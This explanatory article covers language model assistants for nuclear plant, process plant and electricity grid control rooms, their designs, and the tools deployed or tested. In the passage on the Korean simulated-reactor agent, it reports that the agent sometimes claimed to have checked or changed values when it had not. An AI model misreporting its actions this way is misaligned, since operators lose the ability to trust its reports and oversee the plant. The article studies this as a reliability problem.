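# Language model copilots in control rooms and safety-critical operations

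## What does a control room operator do, and where would a language model fit?

A language model copilot is a program that answers a control room operator's questions, explains alarms or suggests what to do next, and leaves the decision to the operator. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and laboratories are building copilots for power stations, electricity grids, chemical plants and hospitals, and a few are already in use. The nuclear industry came to the idea late, and Andreas Bye (2026) recalls in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that only a few years ago nobody there was supposed to mention AI. By March 2026, participants in a session at the US nuclear regulator's conference were debating whether AI would "redefine operational boundaries". Bye, who works at the Halden research project in Norway, thinks the industry should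 first settle what those boundaries are, and that requires looking at how a control room works without AI.

### One disturbance, from drift to shutdown

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through several steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. Pumps replace this water, called feedwater, as it boils away. If the water level in a steam generator falls too far, the reactor loses part of its cooling.

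An automatic controller normally holds the water level without any action from the operator. The *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how it works. The controller compares the steam flowing out with the feedwater flowing in, and the measured level with a target, then adds the two errors and moves the feedwater valve. Above 20 percent power, the target is 44 percent of the instrument range. When the turbine suddenly draws more steam, the water swells and the level rises for a while, even though the vessel needs more water. The designers therefore delay the level signal so that the controller doesn't cut the feedwater at the wrong moment. A person or a language model looking only at the level could make the same mistake.

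Now suppose the valve sticks half closed. The level drifts down, the controller signals the valve to open, the valve does not move, and an alarm sounds. The crew has to work out whether the valve, a pump, the controller or only a level sensor has failed. They compare the three level channels with one another and the feed flow with the steam flow, find the written procedure that fits, switch the valve to manual control and try to open it. When two of the three channels read 21 percent, the protection system shuts the reactor down. The instruments cover only 8 feet of height, so the water can fall less than two feet below its target before the shutdown.

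Operators sometimes shut a reactor down before the automatic system does. At Vogtle Unit 1 in Georgia, in October 2005, a feedwater valve failed closed at full power. The operators tried to reopen it, could not, and shut the reactor down by hand, according to the NRC's event notice (2005). At Farley Unit 2 in Alabama, on 19 June 2025, by contrast, the reactor shut down automatically after the feedwater control system malfunctioned. Auxiliary feedwater then started automatically and the crew stabilised the plant, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 19, 2025*.

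The equipment that shut Farley down shares very little with the rest of the plant. In the design that the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes, each sensor channel has its own wiring and power supply. Two independent sets of logic circuits monitor the channels, and either one can open a breaker that cuts power to the rod drives, so that the control rods drop into the core. A loss of input power leaves the system in a safe state. The control systems use measurements from the protection channels, but isolation amplifiers let those signals pass in only one direction, so a fault in the control systems should not stop the rods from dropping.

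A plant therefore has three layers: automatic control, the operators, and the protection system, whose counterpart in process plants is the safety instrumented system. An assistant belongs with the operators. Bad advice can still do harm with a protection system in place, because the operators' work continues after a shutdown. The fuel keeps producing heat, and the crew must make sure the plant removes it. After a serious disturbance, they follow emergency operating procedures, the approved written steps for such cases. The protection system also acts only on limits that engineers set in advance. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that process plants still depend on people to handle faults that nobody wrote logic for. Operators read the alarms, drawings, procedures and trends together, and look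 for a way to reach a safe state without a shutdown.

### Alarm floods

Diagnosis gets much harder when many alarms arrive at once. A single failed pump can push many measurements past their limits within minutes, each triggering its own alarm. IChemE, the professional institution for chemical engineers, cites the usual definition of an alarm flood, which begins when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage (for example, more than ten in ten minutes) and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours.

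That case comes from *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under the same guidance, every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have time to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse. Neither principle holds in a flood, because nobody can carry out dozens of responses at once. According to Bye, operators often stop reading alarms one by one and look for a familiar pattern, and he thinks language models might help here by adding to the crew's own analysis. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on language model agents for process plants, describes the crew's work in the meantime as interpreting noisy and incomplete evidence, working out which equipment and operating mode it concerns, and carrying out a safe recovery. Much of that work is reading and matching text under time pressure, which explains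 the interest in language models better than any ability they have in physics.

### How an assistant is built

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text, and it answers by producing a likely continuation, one word fragment at a time. It may have learned a lot about pumps in general, but it does not know how a particular pump behaves in a particular plant. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that such a model also does not inherently understand how different sensors interact or how a specific chemical process runs. Most of the engineering in an assistant goes into making up for these gaps.

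The most common remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the plant's manuals, procedures and logs for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, so that the model can base its answer on them and cite them. The assistant also needs live data to answer questions about the plant's current condition. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a data server fed a model the temperatures, pressures, flows, pump speed and control rod position of a laboratory test loop. The model recommended bringing the loop from idle to power generation in steps of 5 percent, with 30-second holds between them. It also flagged impossible readings, such as negative flows, when the experimenters injected them. The demonstration does not show how often the model would make errors in a working plant.

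The remaining component is a set of tools: ordinary programs that search, calculate or simulate, and whose results the model puts into words. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant of this kind that their employer, the turbine maker GE Vernova, has installed at two gas power plants. A turbine's controller runs tens of thousands of small logic blocks, wired together by signals. After a shutdown an engineer traces the wiring backwards to find the conditions that could have caused it, which can take hours. The assistant does the tracing in four steps:

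1. It sorts the question into one of eight permitted types, such as "what drives this signal?", and declines if none fits.
2. It looks up the component that the question names. If the name is ambiguous, it asks which one the user means. In one turbine unit a single block name occurs in more than 150 places.
3. Fixed software walks through a map of the control logic, which at one site has about 221,000 points and covers seven controllers.
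4. The language model explains the result. It runs on a server inside the plant, because site rules keep operational data from leaving.

Fu and Gabriel had given the models more to do in earlier prototypes. In one, a model that reads images reconstructed the wiring from a 6,979-page printout, but only about half of the connections it extracted were right. Controls engineers then told the team that the engineering software could export the same wiring as a file, which loads in under ten seconds. In another prototype, a language model planned its own searches through the map. Fixed plans did the same job with a twentieth as much text for the model to process, and returned identical results on every run. That comparison used 40 questions generated from templates, so it is better evidence on computation and consistency than on how the assistant handles a hurried operator's wording.

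Designers keep the model away from the facts because it can hallucinate, which means making fluent statements that its sources or the facts do not support. Vyas and colleagues list hallucinations and related errors that can occur in a plant: the model may invent the name of a component, propose an action that cannot work, or ignore the limits of a valve or pump. An invented valve number looks exactly like a real one. Retrieval and tools make such errors less likely but do not eliminate them. Fu and Gabriel guarantee only the part of the map that their software retrieves, which they show to the user in a form that the model cannot alter. The model's explanation may still contain mistakes. The wiring map also shows only which conditions *could* have shut the turbine down, and operators need measurements from the event to determine which of them did.

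### Bye's operational boundaries

To decide where in a plant software with this weakness may work, Bye starts from the control loop, which he defines as all the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, including human operators. He examines each region of the loop with the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

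For automatic control, Bye relies on confinement. If software has few inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for exactly the use they intend. His example is a machine-learning controller that held the level of a tank at a chemical plant, a job for which a conventional controller was unsuitable. Confinement and testing deal with the first two risk questions, and back-up safety systems deal with the third. The argument suits that controller better than a language model. Bye notes that engineers can, to a certain extent, validate a machine-learning controller to give the same output for the same input, whereas language models can hallucinate. A chatbot also accepts any text and can return any text, so there is no small set of cases to test. The eight question types at the GE Vernova plants are an attempt to restore some confinement.

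Bye considers the safety systems themselves unready for AI. Engineers secure them with diverse equipment, analog back-ups and formal methods, and the nuclear industry has been sceptical of even ordinary digital electronics in these systems. The one exception he leaves open is for designs in which AI runs alongside a conventional system and the safety case rests on the conventional system.

Bye mostly raises questions about the operators' part of the loop. An assistant could filter alarms, diagnose faults or guide the crew through a procedure. He asks whether it has to be right every time, and whether it should offer several possible causes or one final diagnosis. He also asks whether the crew will believe it when it is wrong, through automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself), and doubt it when it is right. Regulators increasingly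 ask for human oversight, and Bye questions whether that is possible without human insight.

The off-line functions, such as maintenance, design and the review of past incidents, are outside the loop. The users are mostly engineers, who have time to check an answer before anything depends on it. Plants already use language models to search and sort event reports, and Bye sees no regulatory concern in that. He still sees risk in off-line work, because a mistake in maintenance or design can leave a hidden fault for operators to discover later.

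A tool can move into the control loop without anyone noticing. Suppose a plant connects its event-report search to an advisory system in the control room, or gives it to remote experts who can change the process directly. The answers now guide live actions, so Bye would treat the tool like any other advisory system inside the control loop, even if the software has not changed. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), a plan for the American particle physics laboratory, lists interactive queries of procedures among the uses of language models, "supporting real-time decision-making and onboarding". A newcomer learning the job and an operator handling a fault would thus use the same feature, though only the operator would be in the loop. Bye offers no test that would catch every such shift, and doubts that there is a fixed answer to when someone is in the loop.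 His framework is an argument from experience rather than a finding, but it gives a plant a definite question to ask about any tool, namely who uses the output and for what.

### A scale of roles

Assistants also differ in how much of the operator's work they take over. Five roles cover most of the systems that developers have built or proposed, and the stuck feedwater valve illustrates them.

| Role | What the system does | What is left to the operator |
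|---|---|---|
| Finding a document | Brings up the procedure for low steam generator level | Read it and decide whether it applies |
| Summarising plant state | Reports that the level is falling and feed flow is below steam flow | Work out why |
| Diagnosing | Names a stuck valve as the likely cause | Confirm the cause and choose a response |
| Recommending an action | Advises manual control of the valve, then lower power | Judge the advice and act |
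| Carrying it out | Moves the valve | Watch, and step in if necessary |

A copilot in the strict sense goes no further than recommending actions. The GE Vernova assistant is near the bottom of the scale because it finds and explains the programmed conditions but leaves the diagnosis to engineers. The model on the laboratory test loop recommended actions. The design of Vyas and colleagues is harder to place. They insist that the language model never has the authority to execute anything, and a separate program, the validator, has to accept each proposal. But the system then applies the accepted action, so the design as a whole carries out actions, and the validator makes the decision an operator would otherwise make. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* finds that language models are currently most useful in control rooms as back-up assistants.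 It cites an experiment in which a model was much better at tuning a conventional controller for a water tank than at controlling the tank directly.

An error by an assistant low on the scale can still do harm. An assistant that only finds documents can bring up the procedure for the wrong fault two minutes into a disturbance, and the crew may follow it. But an engineer who gets a wrong recommendation about next month's maintenance has time to notice the mistake.

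## Which language model tools do nuclear plants use, and which are only proposed?

American nuclear plants use language models to search documents and speed up paperwork. Assistants meant to diagnose faults or operate reactors are still in laboratories and simulators, and researchers have tested most of them on only a few scenarios. In October 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum covered two products used in the US fleet, NIVA and Nuclearn. Their language models give their output to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations", according to the extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

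| Tool | Status in late 2026 | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron Enterprise | In use at Diablo Canyon, California | Finding a document |
| NIVA | Open to the whole US fleet since August | Finding a document and answering questions about it |
| NIVA's troubleshooting assistant | In development | Diagnosing, perhaps recommending |
| Nuclearn | In use; over 65 US partners, by the company's count | Finding a document |
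| Nuclearn's operator decision support | Announced in October | Not yet specified |
| PRO-AID with a language model | Tried on a laboratory sodium loop | Diagnosing |
| Texas A&M's testbed assistant | Tried on an electrically heated loop | Recommending an action |
| KAERI's agent | Tried on a training simulator | Carrying it out |

### The archive at Diablo Canyon

In November 2024 the start-up Atomic Canyon announced that it had installed Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant owned by the Californian utility PG&E. The software is reportedly the first generative AI system on site at a US nuclear plant (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the plant has more than two billion pages of old technical documents. Neutron Enterprise converts images of pages into text,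 uses retrieval to search the text, and runs on computers at the plant so that the data stays there.

PG&E set a target of cutting document searches from hours to seconds, but did not respond when Communications of the ACM asked for comment for its article *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. Nuclear Engineering International claims that the work at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations. It describes no test and gives no error count, so the claim deserves little weight. A search tool can also fail by missing the relevant page, even if it hallucinates nothing.

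Gizmodo's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence Is Being Used* reported that, for now, the tool only helps people navigate technical reports and regulations. Some lawmakers and AI experts still called for more guardrails because they expected other uses to follow.

### NIVA

Neutron Enterprise searches one plant's records. In 2025 three industry bodies invited developers to compete to build a tool that would search the whole industry's knowledge, and they chose Atomic Canyon, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. The bodies were the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plant owners set standards and share lessons from past events; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities; and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The tool, called the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant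 (NIVA), became available to plants across the country on 18 August 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists INPO as sponsor and EPRI, Austin's employer, as project manager. Five power companies sit on the oversight committee.

NIVA has two working parts. The Knowledge Assistant uses NRC guides, INPO standards and EPRI reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events and takes follow-up questions about the results. Both rely on FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on 53 million pages of NRC documents. FERMI converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software looks for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. An engineer who asks about stuck feedwater valves could therefore find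 a report that uses only the phrase "failed closed". The answers include citations, so the engineer can check the original records.

NIVA covers the industry's documents. An engineer could use it to learn how a type of valve has failed elsewhere, but would need the plant's own records to find out when a particular valve was last repaired. Atomic Canyon sells Neutron for this, connecting it to a plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering files. Axios reports that the company hopes to sign more Neutron contracts now that NIVA is available.

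Plants tried NIVA for six months before the launch. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 sites, was among the first users. World Nuclear News, Axios and Nuclear Engineering International covered the launch, but none reported an error rate or a measured time saving from the pilot. Austin warned on his slides that every screenshot showed unverified output. In September 2025 the industry still had no standard benchmarks for comparing nuclear AI products, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*, and Atomic Canyon had just begun to work on some with Idaho National Laboratory.

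It is hard to say how many plants have adopted NIVA. IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer in 2026 to bring AI into their operations, and that most accepted. That figure covers AI in general, and the extracts on Slashdot give no separate number for NIVA. It also doesn't distinguish a plant where hundreds of engineers use a tool every day from one with a few accounts. Some of the AI in the fleet does not answer questions. For instance, Constellation and Southern Nuclear worked with Blue Wave AI Labs on software that forecasts the thermal limits of boiling water reactors.

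### What troubleshooting would change

A third NIVA assistant, for troubleshooting, would place the tool higher on the scale. Austin says it would produce plans for degraded components or system conditions. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it would take users step by step through mechanical and system questions and suggest where the equipment may have failed. For the stuck feedwater valve, today's NIVA can retrieve earlier reports, while the new assistant might identify the valve's air supply as the likely cause and propose a test. This amounts to diagnosis and comes close to recommending an action.

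The troubleshooting assistant would also cite its sources, so that engineers could check a suggestion before touching the equipment. But citations are less of a safeguard here than when an engineer asks what an NRC guide requires and can confirm the answer on the cited page. If a valve won't open, the assistant might cite an accurate report of a similar valve that lost its air supply at another plant and still give the wrong diagnosis, which engineers could detect only by taking measurements from the valve itself.

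Under the March timetable, the troubleshooting module was due in the second quarter of 2026. In August, Atomic Canyon was still developing it and planned a restricted pilot for later in the year. Whether the module will be inside the control loop, in Bye's sense, depends on who uses it, and Nuclear Engineering International mentions both plant engineers and plant operators.

### Nuclearn and the utilities' own tools

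Nuclearn sells AI software to the nuclear industry, and its co-founder Jerrold Vincent accepts the description "ChatGPT for nuclear". Plants use it to search their records, file documents with the government faster and find out how somebody solved a similar problem before. Their records are extensive because plants document their response to everything from a cracked sidewalk to a reactor fault. The company says it has more than 65 US partners, but we can't tell from that how many reactors use the software. One partner, NuScale, is still developing its small reactors.

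Nuclear Engineering International reports that NuScale's tools, which Nuclearn maintains with another company, NPX, cut the time needed to retrieve information by up to 80 percent in a proof of concept. That figure is the best case, and it doesn't measure whether the search found the right document.

Nuclearn also plans to build tools closer to control-room work. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports an agreement between Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, which builds simulators for training nuclear operators. GSE will give instructors AI tools, for use only in training, for writing scenarios in plain language, summarising a trainee's performance, setting quizzes and explaining the physics of a particular plant. Separately, Nuclearn will use simulator data to add features to its own platform, including "AI-assisted operator decision support" and software that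 looks for early signs of equipment or procedural drift. The announcement does not explain what the decision support would include. Simulators can supply examples of rare faults that few plants have recorded, but a model trained on this data would also learn the simulator's errors.

Some utilities build their own assistants. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes how employees at Southern Nuclear have made agents for maintenance, operations, safety and performance work with Copilot, a general-purpose commercial assistant. The company has documented thousands of uses across its fleet, which suggests that employees find the agents useful but does not show how accurate they are. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) worked with a utility on VIPER, a research tool for predictive maintenance. Other machine-learning software in VIPER makes the diagnosis, and staff can ask the language models about the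 result, its confidence level, the data behind it and related work orders.

Nobody has reported that a US plant uses NIVA or Nuclearn to make live control decisions. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, doesn't expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the IEEE Spectrum report. He cites regulation and risk. An operator on shift could still act on an answer from a document tool.

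### PRO-AID: physics finds the fault, the model explains it

Argonne National Laboratory's design keeps the diagnosis away from the language model altogether. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses faults with equations from physics. They tried it on a loop of liquid sodium at Argonne. One component of the loop is a heat exchanger in which hot sodium warms cold sodium, and the heat that one stream loses has to equal the heat that the other gains. In simplified form, PRO-AID calculates

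r = F₁ (T₁ − T₂) − F₂ (T₄ − T₃)

where F₁ and F₂ are the two flows, the hot stream cools from T₁ to T₂, and the cold stream warms from T₃ to T₄. The result r, called a residual, stays near zero as long as the sensors and the equipment are healthy. If the sensor for T₂ reads 10 degrees too high, r is off by ten times the flow. The system then works in four steps:

1. PRO-AID calculates several such residuals, each from a different set of sensors. Where the loop has no sensor, it works out the missing value from the conservation laws and uses that "virtual sensor" instead. A statistical test decides whether a residual differs from zero by more than measurement noise.
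2. PRO-AID compares the pattern of non-zero residuals with the pattern that each possible fault would produce, and names the fault that fits.
3. A program called the symbolic engine collects the facts for the language model. It holds a map of which sensors, components, faults and residuals depend on one another, and calculates statistics from recent readings. GPT-4 could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time, so the engine also has to select.
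4. GPT-4 puts the diagnosis into words and answers the operator's questions about it.

In the experiment, the facility's staff added 10°C to the reading of one thermocouple, TC 117, at the hot stream's outlet. About a minute later, five residuals, all of which depend on TC 117, had moved away from zero. Three of them use a virtual sensor in place of one of the other thermocouples, so a fault in the replaced thermocouple should not have affected them. PRO-AID correctly identified TC 117 as the faulty sensor. GPT-4 then reported the fault, listed the residuals with their sensors, and explained that the seven other faults it named would have produced different patterns.

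The main attraction of the design is that an operator can check an explanation like this against the equations. The printed answers also show its limits. In one of them, two different residuals have the same internal name, and Dave and colleagues do not comment on it. When they asked about TC 119, a healthy thermocouple, GPT-4 wrote that its readings were becoming less consistent over time and then concluded that it was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but it hardly follows from the description. Here GPT-4 had no finished diagnosis to pass on and was interpreting statistics itself. The symbolic engine limits the information the model receives, but no separate program checks the sentences the model writes.

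The experiment tested one fault in one sensor and involved no operators. It showed that the parts work together, though the correct diagnosis came mostly from PRO-AID. Argonne National Laboratory now describes PRO-AID with a language model as a system that communicates with operators in real time.

### Advice on a test loop

At Texas A&M University, an assistant advised on bringing a test loop from idle to power. The loop uses four electric heaters with a combined 15.7 kilowatts instead of nuclear fuel to warm its fluid, and a motor moves a dummy control rod. The assistant runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It receives live measurements and a forecast from a digital twin, a simulation of the loop that a neural network makes about 600 times faster.

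*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* prints one full exchange with the assistant. The user wanted 1.89 kilowatts of electricity, a notional figure because the loop has no generator, and asked for an analysis of the present state, a forecast and any safety concerns. The assistant quoted the readings correctly, recommended moving the control rod to the position in the forecast, and listed the temperature limits to watch. The loop was idle and the forecast described its state after the power increase, but the assistant misleadingly treated the difference as a shortcoming. It wrote of "insufficient heat generation" although the loop was not yet supposed to be generating heat.

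According to the text, the assistant recommended moving in 5 percent steps with 30-second holds, but the printed answer contains only advice to adjust the rod gradually. The more detailed recommendation may come from another run.

The assistant also repeats the twin's errors. The twin predicted that the loop would need 5.33 kilowatts of heat, and the assistant gave that figure as the target, but the true figure was 5.00. The twin's prediction for electric power was 42 percent too low. An operator who sees only the assistant's fluent summary cannot tell that one of the numbers behind it is much less reliable than the others.

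GPT-4o could only write text in this experiment because the researchers had given it no tools, but their diagram of the system includes a path for sending commands back to the loop. Some of these researchers have also proposed combining a language model with a digital twin to monitor and control advanced reactors remotely.

Jin and Bang (2026) also aim to support remote operation in *Operator Assistance Framework for Heat Pipe Cooled Microreactor using Domain-Specific Language Model*. Microreactors may run in places few people can reach, so the assistant interprets monitoring data without waiting for a question. They trained GPT-2, a small and very old model, on about 228 short dialogues and kept 25 for validation. They consider the assistant's ability to support operators confirmed, and as evidence they show a sample dialogue from a start-up in which the model classified the reactor's state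 and recommended no corrective action. One dialogue about a normal start-up is weak evidence, since the difficult cases are the abnormal ones.

### An agent that operates a simulated reactor

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) ranks highest on the scale and has published the most useful numbers. Its agent operates a small pressurised water reactor simulated in software that the International Atomic Energy Agency distributes for training. The language model picks a ready-made function, such as one that changes the power setting, and fills in the value. Ordinary software then writes that value into the simulator. Separate neural networks diagnose faults and predict the coolant temperature.

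Lee, Kim and Yu (2025), in *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, tested a language model agent on three tasks in a reactor simulator. In the first, the agent brought the reactor from standstill to 8 percent power ten times, taking about 1,500 seconds each time. A human's ten runs took between roughly 1,500 and 1,700 seconds, and the agent was about 7 percent faster on average. In the second, the agent followed a written procedure to lower the power to 90 percent and raise it again, asking the user to approve each step. In the third, the researchers simulated a steam line break and told the agent to diagnose the reactor and begin a cool-down if it predicted a shutdown. The agent recognised the fault and started the cool-down, but the simulator was too limited to complete it.

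During the written procedure, the model sometimes reported that it had checked a variable or changed a value when it had not, and acted only after the user repeated the instruction. Approving each step does not catch this error, because the user gives approval before the action and the false report comes afterward, so the user has to look at the instruments.

The diagnostic network recognised a healthy reactor 98.42 percent of the time, which is good enough for a tool used only on request. If it checked the reactor every second, the same error rate would produce about 57 false diagnoses an hour.

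In a later article, *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, the same group (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) added documents for the agent to consult. In two experiments, they tested whether it could deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which reactors of this type use to absorb neutrons, and whether it could write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. They concluded that the agent could carry out commands and adapt operating parameters. Writing a procedure differs from following one because a mistake in it would affect everyone who later used the procedure.

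These were demonstrations, but *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such an agent is by running one task 100 times with each of two designs. The task was to shut down a simulated reactor and restart it, which took 26 steps and 66 actions. In one design, a single GPT-4o agent did everything. In the other, one GPT-4o agent made a plan, a second, the leader, had to approve it, and a third carried it out.

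The single agent scored 66.12 percent and the team 78.46 percent. Cha and colleagues define the score as the percentage of runs that completed the scenario, but with 100 runs that percentage would be a whole number, so the figures are probably averages that include partly completed runs. Neither design was close to the reliability that a restart would require. The tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and current models might do considerably better.

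Most failures came in the second half, when the agents had to restart the chain reaction and raise the power, and each step depended heavily on earlier ones. The single agent tended to lose track of procedure limits it had looked up earlier. In the team, the leader stopped faulty plans before they reached the simulator, but the restart sometimes stalled because the planner could not produce a plan the leader would accept. In a real plant, the crew would then have to take over a half-finished restart.

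## What is being tried in electricity grid control rooms?

Grid operators spend much of a shift preparing for failures. Electricity flows along every available path between power stations and customers, so when one line trips, its share moves at once to the remaining lines, and one of those may overload and trip too. Operators therefore keep checking whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. Engineers call this contingency analysis, or the N-1 test. If the grid would fail the test, operators redispatch, telling some power stations to produce more and others less to change the flows. They also decide which equipment its owners may take out of service for maintenance, because each outage leaves less margin for the next failure.

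Conventional software already does the calculations. The control room's SCADA system collects measurements and sends commands, and an energy management system estimates the state of the grid and runs the N-1 test. But people still have to read the documents that govern grid operation. The standards of NERC, the North American grid reliability body, run to 1,926 pages according to *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), and operators also have to know regional and company procedures. Most language model projects for grids began as ways to help with this reading, though several now do more.

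| Tool | Stage in late 2026 | What it reads | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT | Research platform | Live measurements, contingency results, procedures | Carry out its own suggestions |
| SEA-IT | In development | Alarms and operating instructions | Go ahead without the operator's "yes" |
| OATI Genie | In production at the California ISO | Outage requests, past outages, procedures | Make the final decision on an outage |
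| GridCompanion | First trials at grid operators | Data from existing control room software | Change anything in that software |
| GridMind | Laboratory prototype | Standard test networks | Give a number that no solver produced |
| Greek digital twin assistant | Benchmark tests | Stored measurements and a network model | Use a tool that is not on its list |

### Alarms and suggested actions

eGridGPT comes from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies. In the design, an operator asks a question while live measurements stream in, and the model drafts possible responses. A digital twin simulates each one and filters out any that would cause serious harm, such as a major outage. The operator can add a complication, for example a failed communication link, and run the simulation again before deciding.

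The published evidence covers a much smaller job. A grid's real-time model and its planning model often use different names for the same equipment, and staff need weeks to match them. Choi and colleagues gave this task to Mistral 7B, a small open model, which produced matches within a minute. They then simulated one grid event with both the matched planning model and the real-time model, and the resulting curves were very similar. They do not report how many matches were wrong. They also describe testing eGridGPT on the exams that human operators must pass, but report no scores.

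The laboratory has since built an alarm tool, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT), on top of eGridGPT. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives 1,000 alarms an hour as the kind of load it should handle. That is about 170 every ten minutes, and ten in that time are enough to count as a flood. The slides show an imagined disturbance in which substations stop sending measurements, lines overload and the frequency falls. SEA-IT suggests three steps, each with a yes/no question: restart the data link, rerun the power flow calculation, and redispatch generation. The operator approves each step with a single letter, although the first two can do little harm and the third changes what power stations produce while some of the measurements are missing.

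*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists obstacles that the developers still face. Utilities keep their data under confidentiality agreements, so there is little to train on, and the training data may include nothing like the extreme events in which operators most need help. Neither set of slides reports a test of SEA-IT.

A similar tool, aLLarMa, answers plain-English questions about alarms and has a public demonstration site. Its developer, EPRI (2026), keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that this eliminates hallucinations, but doesn't describe a test. This year EPRI added "basic suggested actions", a step from summarising the state of the grid towards recommending what to do.

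### California's outage requests

The California Independent System Operator (ISO) runs most of the state's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. In the western area, it receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day, which take about 40 hours of analysts' time to review. Khuhro gives these figures in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the ISO's assistant, Genie.

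The California ISO began piloting Genie, OATI's generative AI platform, in July 2025 (Smart Energy International, *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, 2025). The ISO's chief executive, Mainzer, wrote in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (2025) that the pilot was meant to help manage planned maintenance requests better. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, Genie consists of several agents with narrow jobs. One picks out keywords from the free-text notes on a request, using the ISO's own dictionary, and flags discrepancies. Another looks for similar past outages, and others compile a nightly report. Staff tested four agents one at a time so that they could check each agent's results before combining them.

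DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), an industry conference programme, still described Genie as under development in February 2026. Khuhro now reports that it is in production. Each night it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and looking up a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes.

All of these results measure speed, which the ISO also chose as its first measure of success. How often Genie passes a request it should have flagged matters more for safety, but nobody has published that rate. When the panel's audience asked how to test for missed events, the speakers recommended comparing AI outputs with classical methods and keeping people as a second check. That check gets weaker if reviewers look closely only at the requests the report flags.

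Reviewers have time to check the nightly report before the outage begins, so producing it is close to what Bye calls off-line work, even though Khuhro describes the setting as "a live control room". Another agent monitors critical outages continuously and sends alerts as conditions change. Operators may act on those alerts straight away, which puts that agent inside the control loop.

GridCompanion, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, helps with fault analysis, grid data and documentation under a stricter technical limit. According to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026), it has a read-only connection to the control room's software and runs on the grid operator's own computers, with models such as Mistral Small 4. A read-only connection is a better safeguard than instructing the model not to send commands, because it leaves the software no way to send one. The first trials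 in working grid environments have begun, but Fraunhofer has not published any figures from them.

Other grid operators are setting the same limit in writing. PJM, which manages the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, held a meeting on AI in October 2026. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), named outage planning as one promising use and ruled out autonomous operation of the grid.

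### Why a solver produces the numbers

To find out whether a line will overload, someone has to solve the power flow equations. For each node of the network, which engineers call a bus, one of them is

P_i = V_i Σ_k V_k [G_ik cos(θ_i − θ_k) + B_ik sin(θ_i − θ_k)]

Here P_i is the net power fed in at bus i, V is a bus's voltage and θ its phase angle. G and B describe the electrical connections, and the sum runs over bus i itself and every bus connected to it. A second set of equations covers reactive power. Because the voltage at each bus depends on the voltages at neighbouring buses, a solver can't work through the equations one bus at a time. It guesses all the voltages, calculates how far the equations are from balancing, and corrects the guess until the error is negligible.

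A language model answering from its training has no such procedure, and might give a line's loading as 97 percent of its limit when the true figure is 112 percent. An engineer can check that a solver's answer satisfies the equations. Designers of grid assistants therefore divide the work much as Fu and Gabriel did for turbines. The model chooses a calculation and fills in its inputs, the solver runs it, and the model explains the output.

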